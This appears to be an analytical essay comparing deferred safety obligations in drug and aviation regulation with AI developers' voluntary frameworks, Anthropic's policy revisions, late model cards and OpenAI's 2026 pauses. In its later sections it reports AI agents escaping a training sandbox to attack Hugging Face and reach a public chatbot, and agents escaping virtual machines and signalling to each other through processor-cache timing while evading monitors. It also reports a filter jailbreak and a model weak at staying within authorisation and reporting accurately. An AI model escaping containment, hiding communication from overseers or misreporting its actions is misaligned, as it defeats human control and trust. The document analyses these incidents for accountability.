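Let C = 40, q = 0.2, F = 50 and V = 500, with the amounts in millions of pounds. Before launch, the regulator can withhold permission until the company finishes, so r = 1. Defaulting would cost 10 + 500 = 510, so the company spends the 40. After launch, the regulator would have to take away a product that people are using. If r falls to 0.05, defaulting costs 10 + 25 = 35 on average, which is 5 less than doing the work.

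Growing sales raise V, which gives a company more reason to be careful, but they also lower r, because withdrawing the product hurts patients, passengers or employees who have broken no promise. When the FDA proposed withdrawing midodrine in 2010, it gave way within weeks to the patients who relied on the drug. If sales double V to 1,000 while r drops to 0.02, the company's expected loss still falls from 25 to 20.

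In the original example, a small change would restore compliance. Either an r above 6% or a fine above 75 at the same odds is enough. An owed study is harder to enforce because its result may end the product. If there is a 20% chance of that, doing the study costs the company 40 + 100 = 140 on average, and r has to exceed 26%.

The formula shows the direction and rough size of the pressure, but it can't predict what a particular company will do. It leaves out lawsuits, reputation and the consciences of the people involved, and most drug companies do finish their trials eventually.

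A company can also try to get the rule changed. Suppose lobbying costs L and succeeds with probability s, and the company can still do the work in time if it fails. Lobbying then pays whenever L < sC. With L = 2 and C = 40, it is worth trying if the chance of success is above 5%. This is true even before launch, when r = 1. A hold point stops a company from ignoring its obligation, but it also gives the company a strong reason to lobby for the hold point's removal.

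### The crew-alerting deadline

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor set off a confusing series of cockpit alarms while an automatic system pushed the aircraft's nose down. Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. From 27 December 2022, the act barred the Federal Aviation Administration from certifying a new airliner unless it had a modern crew-alerting system, which ranks warnings by urgency to help pilots decide what to deal with first.

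The FAA had already certified the MAX 8 and MAX 9 without such a system. Boeing had expected to get two more versions, the smaller MAX 7 and the larger MAX 10, certified before the deadline, but by mid-2022 the company was clearly going to miss it. Its chief executive, David Calhoun, said Boeing might cancel the MAX 10 if Congress did not help. Boeing also argued that pilots who switch between versions of the MAX are less likely to make mistakes if the alerts work the same way in all of them. Relatives of the crash victims opposed a waiver. Congress included one in a large spending bill, which President Biden signed on 29 December 2022, two days after the deadline.

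In return, Congress required two improvements that Boeing had been developing for the MAX 10. One adds another way to calculate the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, which faulty sensors misreported in the crashes. The other lets pilots silence false stall and overspeed warnings. Every newly built MAX must have both starting one year after the FAA certifies the MAX 10. Two years after that, airlines may no longer fly any MAX without them.

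The waiver also added safety requirements. The 2020 law had left the MAX 8s and 9s already in service alone, whereas the new terms cover all of them and address the kind of false alarm that occurred in the crashes. But the original deadline was about as strong as a hold point can be, since the FAA had no power to certify the two new models without the system, and Congress waived it as soon as it was about to cost a manufacturer and its customers a great deal of money. Although neither model had yet carried a paying passenger, airlines had ordered hundreds of them and workers depended on building them, so members of Congress faced the same problem as a regulator deciding on a withdrawal.

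The retrofit also has no fixed date, because its deadline depends on when the FAA certifies the MAX 10. At the start of 2026 the FAA had still not done so, and Boeing expected approval later that year. The existing fleet therefore has until at least 2029, more than six years after the deadline that Congress waived. Boeing has good reason to want the certificate quickly, so it is unlikely to stall on purpose. But any other problem that delays certification also delays the improvements to older aircraft, much as slow start-up tests postponed the replacement of Flamanville's vessel head.

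### The anti-ice exemption

Boeing's second case involves a fault in the system that keeps ice off the front of the engines. If pilots leave it on for more than about five minutes in dry air, it can overheat the engine inlet, and pieces could break off and hit the aircraft. In August 2023, as an interim safeguard, the FAA required pilots of the MAX 8s and 9s in service to switch the system off within five minutes of leaving icy conditions. The safeguard depends on pilots remembering to do this.

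The MAX 7 has the same fault. Late in 2023, Boeing asked the FAA to exempt the aircraft from the relevant safety standards until 31 May 2026. The exemption would have let it enter service on the condition that pilots followed the five-minute rule, and given engineers until that date to design a permanent repair.

On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight. The accident drew attention to all of Boeing's pending requests, even though it was unrelated to the anti-ice system. Senator Tammy Duckworth, who chaired the Senate's aviation subcommittee, urged the FAA to refuse the exemption. Boeing withdrew its request on 29 January and said it would build the repair into the MAX 7 before certification.

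The hazard and the interim safeguard stayed the same during those weeks, but the request became politically riskier to make, and the FAA probably became less likely to grant it. An ordinary request became unacceptable only after an unrelated accident, which suggests that public attention is an erratic way to enforce safety rules.

Refusing the exemption did little to reduce exposure to the fault directly, since more than a thousand other MAX aircraft were flying with it. The refusal mattered more because it gave Boeing a stronger incentive to finish designing the repair. The MAX 7 could not enter service without it, and Boeing could then fit the same design to the older aircraft. With an exemption, Boeing would have owed the repair on a fleet that the FAA was very unlikely to ground. The MAX 7 was still uncertified when 2026 began, so Boeing would at best have narrowly met the promised date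 of May 2026.

### The Seoul commitments

AI developers make most of their safety promises to the public, not to a regulator. There is no permission for anyone to withdraw, so rV is close to zero, which leaves mainly the damage to a company's reputation if it breaks its word.

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to state the level at which the company would consider a risk intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below that level.

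*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that four more companies had since joined and that twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025. Ten of the twelve were among the original sixteen. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the Seoul summit began, while Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the last days before the Paris summit. Ten months after the due date, six of the original signatories were missing from the list: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.

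Elon Musk's company xAI had published only a draft by the deadline. It said it would publish a revised version by 10 May 2025 but didn't do so until August. As far as is publicly known, the companies that published late or not at all faced no penalty, and they kept releasing models.

Publishing a framework was also easier than writing a strong one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine frameworks with conditions for halting deployment and eight with conditions for halting development. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing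 development, and the frameworks often did not make clear who could make the final decision.

AI companies had been managing such risks for only a few years, so low scores were to be expected. The scores also measure what a company has written down, which may be better or worse than what it does. But a company that matched the best competitor on each criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the gap comes from companies choosing not to adopt policies that at least one competitor already has.

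### Promises that depend on competitors

Several developers have made their safeguards conditional on what other developers do. OpenAI promises in its Preparedness Framework not to deploy a model with "High" dangerous capabilities until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI added that it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

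These limits make the clause much narrower than permission to copy the least careful company. But OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them. Stelling and colleagues warn that if companies measure risk relative to each other, standards could fall across the industry, and each company could truthfully say it had added little to the danger.

Anthropic widened its version of this clause over time. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research centre GovAI, the company's first Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version onwards, the company could loosen them if another developer was about to reach one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards and this posed a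 serious risk to the world. Anthropic put the wider clause in a footnote, and many readers still regarded the policy as a firm promise to stop.

### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic built its original policy from conditional promises. If a model gained a certain capability, such as being able to significantly help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, the company would need a stricter set of safeguards. It called these sets AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. It described ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined.

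The table compares Version 2.2 (2025) of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* with Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Central promise | A "public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards | Plans for Anthropic itself, plus stricter recommendations for the industry that it "cannot commit to following" alone |
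| If safeguards are not ready | Use interim measures that protect equally well, or else withdraw the model; pause training of similarly capable models until security is adequate | Delay highly capable models in two situations that depend on competitors |
| If competitors are less careful | May lower its requirements, but must acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act | Explain in a published report why it is going ahead |
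| Security against state-backed thieves | Required at the highest threshold for automated AI research | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Future safety work | Standards to define and meet before models reach the next threshold | Dated public goals that are "not hard commitments" |

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both limited to models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In the first, Anthropic has a significant lead, meaning clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, and the promise lasts only as long as the lead. In the second, every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, and Anthropic will delay until its own are at least as good. Neither promise applies if even one leading competitor is careless and close behind.

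Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections whatever others do. It also promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor's better safeguard that costs about the same. In a list of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, which is true of any company and adds no obligation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, keeps the section on commitments related to competitors.

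### The reasons for the change

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons when it announced the new policy. First, tests had proved too ambiguous to show when a model had crossed a threshold. On biological weapons, the company could no longer argue convincingly that its models were safe, but it couldn't show that they were dangerous, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. Second, governments had moved slowly and become more interested in competitiveness. Third, the safeguards for later levels might be impossible for one company to build. RAND, a research institute, had described the strongest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

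These reasons rest on an argument about collective action. If one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the developer that stopped can no longer do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

Whether stopping would reduce harm depends on where the customers go. Suppose a developer's model causes 6 units of expected harm a month, and the same use of a careless competitor's model would cause 8. If the developer stops, total harm rises if more than three quarters of the use moves to the competitor and falls if less does. If competitors are equally careful, stopping can't increase this kind of harm, so this argument against stopping works only for a company that is safer than the alternatives. Every company has a reason to believe it is safer,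 and no one has good measurements of the harm from either model. The longer-term claim that a careful company at the frontier makes the whole industry safer is even harder to check.

The old policy also gave Anthropic a perverse incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold because, as Williams and Freund explain, doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. This fits the incentive model, which predicts that when the company that owes the work also decides whether it is due, a higher C makes the company more tempted to conclude that it isn't.

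### Smaller revisions before the large one

Anthropic had loosened its policy before. The first version required it to repeat its capability tests every three months. It once finished three days late and reported the delay itself. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one had led to rushed tests. The explanation is believable and the delay hardly mattered, but Anthropic responded to a missed deadline partly by giving itself more time.

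The change of 14 May 2025 was more significant. Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders, such as employees with continuing access to a model's weights, from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop from stealing them. Previously it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Later that month, it applied ASL-3 to a model for the first time. Anthropic explained the change by saying that the main risk came from large numbers of people getting round a model's safeguards, and that the few employees capable of stealing the weights added little to that risk.

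The reasoning may be correct, but the timing makes it hard for an outsider to tell whether Anthropic had learned something about the threat or found the original standard too difficult to meet in time. The same problem exists elsewhere in the industry. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies' commitments seemed to have weakened without a clear justification, and noted that without a record of changes and reasons, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is adapting or retreating. Anthropic does publish such a record, which makes it possible to criticise its revisions in this much detail.

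### How the Frontier Safety Roadmap has gone so far

Anthropic has replaced the later safety levels with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals with target dates. It hopes the embarrassment of missing a goal will make parts of the company cooperate on work that may conflict with commercial priorities. It also says it will try not to weaken goals just because it can't meet them.

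The goals resemble the non-binding commitments that nuclear operators make to the NRC. The table combines Anthropic's current list (2026) with the earlier goals and outcomes in its *Previous goals* (2026), as of 19 October 2026.

| Goal | First target date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Report on how keeping more customer data could improve safeguards | 1 April 2026 | Finished 29 March; no follow-up goal |
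| Start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Two under way by 2 April |
| First phase of a study of an isolated, highly secure research network | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September; "broadly achieved" |
| Prototype for checking which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Built |
| Policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | Recorded as met on 8 July |
| Checks that Claude follows its constitution, Anthropic's published principles for the model | 1 October 2026 | Partly done; goal retired |
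| Automated attacks on safeguards that outperform outside testers | 1 January 2027 | Declared complete 6 October 2026 |
| Policy proposal on evaluators embedded in AI companies | 15 December 2026 | Open |
| Automated investigation of cyber attacks | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Central records and AI monitoring of all critical development work | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Policy proposal on the pace of AI development | 15 January 2027 | Open |
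| Broad improvements in security | 1 July 2027 | Open |

Much of the work got done in the first eight months, some of it early, which is a respectable record. The best-documented result is the automated testing of safeguards. Anthropic had been paying outsiders to find ways past the filters that block help with biological weapons. Across 8 questions and 3 generations of filters, the automated system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied it in the other. It needed one or two days, while the outsiders had weeks or months. However, the original goal also included filters for chemical weapons, and the published comparison covers only biological ones.

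Ten days before its study of a secure network was due, Anthropic postponed the deadline, explaining that other security work would do more good. The study met the new deadline but was 138 days late by the original one, which is the date the FDA would use. Anthropic also acknowledged that it had not concentrated on the physical security controls included in the original description. Its reason for the delay seems sensible, and there is no sign that staff were moved to commercial work instead. But nobody outside the company had to agree to the new date, or to the judgement that the rest of the work was good enough.

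Anthropic retired its goal on Claude's constitution 18 days after it was due. It had kept the published document up to date and included the checks in its safety assessments. It had tested its own arguments for safety less extensively than it intended, and it stopped routinely checking samples of its training data because this found nothing that other reviews had missed. Dropping an unproductive check is reasonable, but in a licensing system the company would have had to convince the regulator first, and it could not have responded to a missed date by retiring the goal.

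Anthropic could miss every date in the Roadmap and still release a model on schedule, because no release depends on meeting the goals. The Roadmap therefore puts pressure on the company through its reputation, which is much weaker than the pressure of a hold point that blocks release until the work is done. Anthropic can even meet one goal, the proposal on the pace of AI development, by publishing an explanation of why there will be no proposal.

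### Is "we will stop later" an empty promise?

Critics had doubted promises of this kind long before 2026. A company that promises to stop later doesn't have to change anything that day, and it may make the promise because it doesn't expect to have to keep it. When a worrying test result arrives, people with a great deal at stake will look for the smallest fix that lets work resume. They can say that the evidence is unclear or that a more reckless competitor would take over. On this view, the promises also do harm by reassuring governments that might otherwise have passed a law.

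The sums support the critics. Since announcing the new policy, Anthropic has raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. A pause that reduced the company's value by 1% would cost its owners almost $10 billion. By comparison, California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework. In the terms of the model, C has become enormous and qF is still tiny, so whether a developer keeps its promise depends almost entirely on reputation and conscience.

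Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that Anthropic now has "almost no meaningful commitments" about releasing models. He writes that it promises to make a good argument for safety, but decides for itself what counts as one. The second point is largely right, although Anthropic has added some outside scrutiny, which can embarrass it but can't stop a release. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps choose the company's directors, has been able to request an external review of Anthropic's risk reports and has had to approve the reviewers.

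Such promises can still achieve something, though. Anthropic says its old policy pushed it to develop better filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons, because it needed them to meet the ASL-3 standard. This is the company's own account, but the filters exist, and the account fits the incentive model: the obligation was attached to a launch, the burden was moderate, and the company did the work. The promises Anthropic gave up were the ones that might have required it to stop for years. Company promises seem able to produce safeguards that delay a launch by weeks or months, but there is no good evidence yet that they can produce a long pause.

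Williams and Freund defend the revision, though their first reaction was negative. As they see it, Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the promise and paused, which Anthropic believed would have meant losing its influence on safety. It could have kept the promise and used its escape clause, which would have tempted it to understate how much risk it was adding. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and publish more about its risks. They prefer the last option, partly because they never thought a pause was likely. But they also see a loss, because breaking a public promise to pause would have attracted far more attention than publishing a report in which the company admits high risk and justifies going ahead. Other companies may copy the weaker promise without the added openness.

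A more general argument for allowing revisions is that nobody in 2023 could specify the right safeguards for the models of 2026, and a company that can't correct a bad rule will waste effort on it or obey it only on paper. Similarly, insisting on the NRC's 2007 deadline for sump clogging would not have produced the missing knowledge of chemistry. Karnofsky, who led the work on Anthropic's new policy, had already argued for frequent revision.

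That argument justifies changing how a company achieves a given level of safety. It is a weaker justification for changing the level itself, and Anthropic did both in February 2026. Replacing fixed lists of controls with a duty to argue that a model is safe may well be an improvement. Making that duty depend on competitors lowers what the company has promised the public, however good its reasons are. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose such changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. No regulator has to agree first, whereas the NRC would have to for a reactor.

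## How do AI developers release models with safety work outstanding?

AI developers have released models before publishing a safety report, building a safeguard, or deciding how dangerous the model was. In the best-known cases, they finished the missing report or feature within weeks or months. The quality of that work is much harder to judge, because the developer usually chose the obligation, set the deadline and assessed the result.

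| Product | Still owed | Protection in the meantime | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, launched 25 March 2025 | Model card and technical report | Google's own tests before launch | Card on 16 April, longer report in late June |
| ChatGPT, public since 2022 | Parental controls, due within a month of 2 September 2025 | The model's existing safety training | Launched 29 September 2025 |
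| ChatGPT | Age prediction, announced 16 September 2025 with no date | Age as stated by the user | Rollout began 20 January 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4, launched 22 May 2025 | A decision on whether it needed ASL-3 safeguards | The ASL-3 safeguards themselves | Apparently never settled |
| Claude Fable 5, launched 9 June 2026 | More precise filters | Filters that deliberately block too much | Suspended 12 June, back on 1 July with a stricter filter |
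| GPT-6 Astra, launched 3 September 2026 | Wider access to its cyber functions | Refusals for the public, full access for a few testers | Still a plan at launch |

### Late system cards

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, although it had promised governments that it would report publicly on the risks of its most capable models. On 2 April 2025 a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The report appeared two weeks later, 22 days after the launch.

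Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, pointed out that without a model card the public could not tell whether Google had run any safety evaluations.

Google said it considered the March version experimental and would document the model fully when it became generally available. By the end of March, however, anyone with a free account could use it. Google declared the model generally available on 17 June, 12 weeks after the launch. Because the report was tied to that declaration, Google could decide when it fell due by choosing when to drop the word "experimental", however many people were already using the model. The deadline for retrofitting older 737 MAX aircraft has a similar weakness.

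When Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) arrived, it postponed two more documents. It promised a detailed technical report after general availability and said a separate report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon", which set no deadline. According to Fortune (2025), a longer report seems to have appeared in late June, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* dates the card's last update to 27 June. The longer report was roughly on time by Google's own terms, but it came about three months after people began using the model.

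In August 2025 a group of British lawmakers accused Google of a breach of trust over the delay. Google replied that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had checked the model. This may well be true, but it doesn't answer the complaint that the public could not read the results while deciding whether to use the model.

The card's contents were a problem as well as its date. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) quotes an AI governance expert who called the April card "meager". Nobody had specified what the card had to cover, so Google could meet its obligation with a thin document, which a drug company can't do with a trial it owes to the FDA.

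Other developers have also published safety documents late. OpenAI launched Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, on 2 February 2025 and published its system card on 25 February. Only subscribers to OpenAI's most expensive plan could use the tool during those three weeks, which limited the exposure. xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, and its model card is dated 20 August, six weeks later. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. That description may have been fair, but the case shows that a developer who decides which models need a card can exempt its own releases.

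### Dated promises about teenagers

OpenAI gave a clearer date when it promised parental controls for ChatGPT. On 26 August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued the company, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged him. The same day, OpenAI acknowledged that the model's safety training could become less reliable in long conversations. A week later it promised parental controls within a month, and it released them 27 days after that. The controls let parents link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, turn off features such as memory, and receive an alert if OpenAI detects signs of serious distress.

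OpenAI met the deadline, but the interim safeguard was weak. Teenagers could still use ChatGPT throughout September, protected mainly by training that OpenAI had just said could fail in long conversations. The company could have capped conversation length for users who gave their age as under 18.

Anyone with two accounts can confirm that the controls exist, but that doesn't show whether they protect a teenager who doesn't want them. In October 2025, Geoffrey Fowler of the Washington Post reported that he had bypassed them within minutes by logging out and opening a new account.

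To close that gap, OpenAI needed a way to recognise teenagers who don't say they are teenagers. It announced in September 2025 that it was building one, but gave no launch date, and began to introduce it 18 weeks later. The system estimates a user's age from signals such as the times of day they are active and the age of the account. If the estimate is uncertain, the system applies the settings for teenagers, and adults who are misclassified can prove their age with a selfie. Outsiders can see that the system is running, but can't easily measure how often it mistakes a 15-year-old for an adult.

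Italy's data protection authority had already objected to ChatGPT's lack of an age check, among other things, in March 2023, and OpenAI took the service offline in Italy for about a month. The authority then required a proper age check for Italian users by 30 September 2023. OpenAI introduced its global system more than two years after that deadline.

By late 2025 OpenAI also had a commercial reason to finish the work. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December. In December the company postponed this until 2026. The executive in charge of its products said she wanted age prediction to improve first, so the age check served as a hold point for that one feature.

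### Claude Opus 4: safeguards before the verdict

Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 first and postponed the assessment of whether the model required them. Its tests had not established whether the model had reached the biological weapons threshold for ASL-3. In one trial, people wrote plans for acquiring such a weapon, and those who used the model scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet.

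Anthropic had ruled out the danger for every earlier model, but concluded that it could not do so for this one. It switched on the ASL-3 safeguards as a "precautionary and provisional" step, rather than delaying the launch until it had an answer or launching with the ordinary safeguards while it kept testing. The ASL-3 safeguards included filters that check conversations in real time for help with weapons, and more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model's weights.

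In the break-even model, a sound interim safeguard of this kind brings H0 down to about H1 on the first day, so an overrun does the public almost no harm. Anthropic does not appear to have announced a final answer for Opus 4, and it has since released more capable models with the same safeguards. If those safeguards work, the missing answer matters little. The burden falls on Anthropic, which pays to run the filters, and on biologists whose harmless questions get blocked.

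The approach depends on having the stronger safeguard ready. Anthropic had been preparing for ASL-3 for many months but still loosened the security standard eight days before the launch. A developer without a finished safeguard has to choose between waiting and accepting the risk.

### Launching with functions switched off

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic used a similar approach against cyber attacks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI thought its unreleased model Astra might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI said it held back internal work on Astra until that work met a new security standard.

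OpenAI confirmed the critical rating on 1 September and began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full abilities. OpenAI plans to widen access, with looser filters, through a programme called Daybreak.

The hard part of that plan is telling network defenders from attackers, since both ask for much the same help. If OpenAI never solves the problem, defenders will go without a useful tool, but the public will be no less protected than on launch day. That is a safer default than the one at Flamanville. Under this plan, OpenAI also has little commercial reason to delay the work, but it has good reason to declare the work finished early, because looser filters make the product more valuable. The most important date is therefore when OpenAI widens access, and the strength of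 the plan depends on what the company has to demonstrate before then, and to whom.

Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5 on similar terms in June. It runs on the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners for defensive work. Fable 5 has extra filters called classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic set them to block many requests that it knew were probably harmless, so that a dangerous request would get through only if it looked very innocent. Fortune (2026) reported that Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, told followers that the filters were "a little too trigger-happy for launch" and that he hoped the company could tune them over time.

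Anthropic launched with filters that blocked more than it wanted and put off making them more precise. This order makes sense only if the filters reliably block what they are meant to block.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Three days after the launch, the US government in effect took Fable 5 off the market. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes an order received on 12 June that barred all foreign nationals, including US residents and Anthropic employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off all its customers.

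The cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around the filters. Using a certain kind of prompt, they got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was a minor finding. Several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and all eight that the company tested, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If that is right, the bypass gave attackers nothing they didn't already have. Anthropic also said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of dangerous behaviour. It warned that recalling every model with a narrow bypass would stop nearly all new releases, since no developer can prevent every such bypass.

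In the government's defense, it had to decide quickly. Fable 5 contained one of the strongest hacking models in existence, and its filters were the main difference between it and the restricted version. A credible team had bypassed them within days. Nobody could yet be sure that the gap in the filters was small, and a suspension was less disruptive then than it would have been after a year of use.

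Both positions were reasonable on 12 June. Anthropic's became stronger over the following days because the government could repeat the comparison with other models. The bigger fault was the procedure. According to Anthropic, the letter contained no details of the danger, and no rule had specified beforehand what kind of bypass would end the company's right to sell the model. Bayer and Nichino at least knew from the start what finding would end their permission to sell flubendiamide. Anthropic itself said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

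Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government approved the return of Mythos 5 to some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. Customers got Fable 5 back the next day, 19 days after losing it.

Anthropic also made broader promises to give government testers early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, report serious bypasses quickly, contribute staff and computing power to joint research, and help write a common industry standard. It is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale that rates how serious a bypass is by how much ability it unlocks, how many tasks it unlocks that ability for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it.

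The specific repair was finished and tested before the model returned. The four promises had no dates, and the announcement doesn't make the sale of Fable 5 conditional on them. The new classifier also blocks more harmless programming requests than the old one did. Anthropic says it will keep refining the new classifier, so Fable 5 returned with somewhat more of this work left to do than when it was first released.

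### Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it would hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to a model it had launched that month. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised and for telling them accurately what it had done. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes her explaining that GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at continuing when it met an obstacle, which makes a model more useful but may also make it more likely to do something nobody allowed.

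OpenAI could have shipped the model with a warning and a promise to repair it. It may have waited partly because waiting did little harm. When a company already sells an earlier version, the public loses only the difference between the two during a delay. Suppose the old model brings monthly benefits of £10 million and harm of £3 million, and the new one brings benefits of £11 million but harm of £6 million until the company repairs it. The new model does more good than harm, yet each month of early release leaves the public £2 million worse off, because people switch from a product worth £7 million a month to one worth £5 million. Frequent releases therefore weaken the case for launching any one model before its safety work is finished.

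In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, several academics welcomed OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford said such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed does not necessarily remove the underlying problem, so OpenAI would need evidence that the improvement holds in new situations. A better score on the same tests would therefore be weak support for releasing a repaired version.

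### OpenAI's pause and restart

OpenAI's pause in September 2026 applied to training rather than release, but it is an example of a company doing the safety work before going ahead. It was the company's second pause of the summer. In July, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had stopped some of its training for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned runs.

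After July, OpenAI removed many of the connections through which a model in training could reach the internet, but it kept some for purposes such as logging and authentication. In September, an agent in a training run got past the remaining restrictions and used a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Associated Press, 2026).

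OpenAI restarted training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to a passage from its own post quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The pause therefore began on 20 September.

OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to break out of the training environment to find remaining weaknesses. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* quotes OpenAI's finding that the agents discovered flaws in "almost every one" of the services it had left connected. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes two other weaknesses. Agents escaped from virtual machines, the software compartments meant to contain them, and passed messages to each other by changing data in a processor's cache and timing how long it took to load.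 OpenAI repaired the flaws, added monitoring, and cut off all internet access for frontier training. Agents now practise on a stored copy of web pages.

OpenAI reported that its agents had found no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, though a route could still exist. Outside reviewers had not verified some of the fixes OpenAI reported, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

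The order of events was still better than in most of the releases. OpenAI named no restart date in advance, so the date depended on when the work was finished, and the pause gave the company a strong reason to finish it. But OpenAI had also made repairs before its earlier restart in August, and an agent still got out about a month after the company announced them. Completing the known repairs doesn't help much if others are needed. Cutting off the internet is a sounder response because it also blocks routes that nobody has found, except those that run through a flaw in the isolation itself.

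OpenAI says it will keep training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but according to Engadget it has not said what those improvements would be. As with Astra's restricted functions, a long delay would inconvenience the company but do the public little harm. OpenAI published its account on 23 October, 22 days after the restart, so nobody outside the company could use it to object beforehand.

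### What a company's own account can establish

Most of the evidence about these cases comes from the companies themselves. Their accounts are reliable on things anyone can check, such as the date of a model card or the existence of a parental control. Their embarrassing admissions are also fairly credible. OpenAI had little to gain from inventing a second escape, or from saying that it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

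A company's account is much weaker evidence of whether a safeguard works or why the company made a decision. Outsiders can confirm that GPT-6.1 Astra did not launch in September, but not what standard it had to meet, whether OpenAI set that standard before seeing the results, or whether GPT-6 Astra would have met it. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, noted that the published information does not show how likely the model was to cause harm. OpenAI also made the announcement a day before technology executives met President Trump to discuss AI, when appearing cautious was useful. The timing is no reason to think the stated concern was false, since holding back a product costs money, but it makes the announcement a poor measure of how strict the company usually is.

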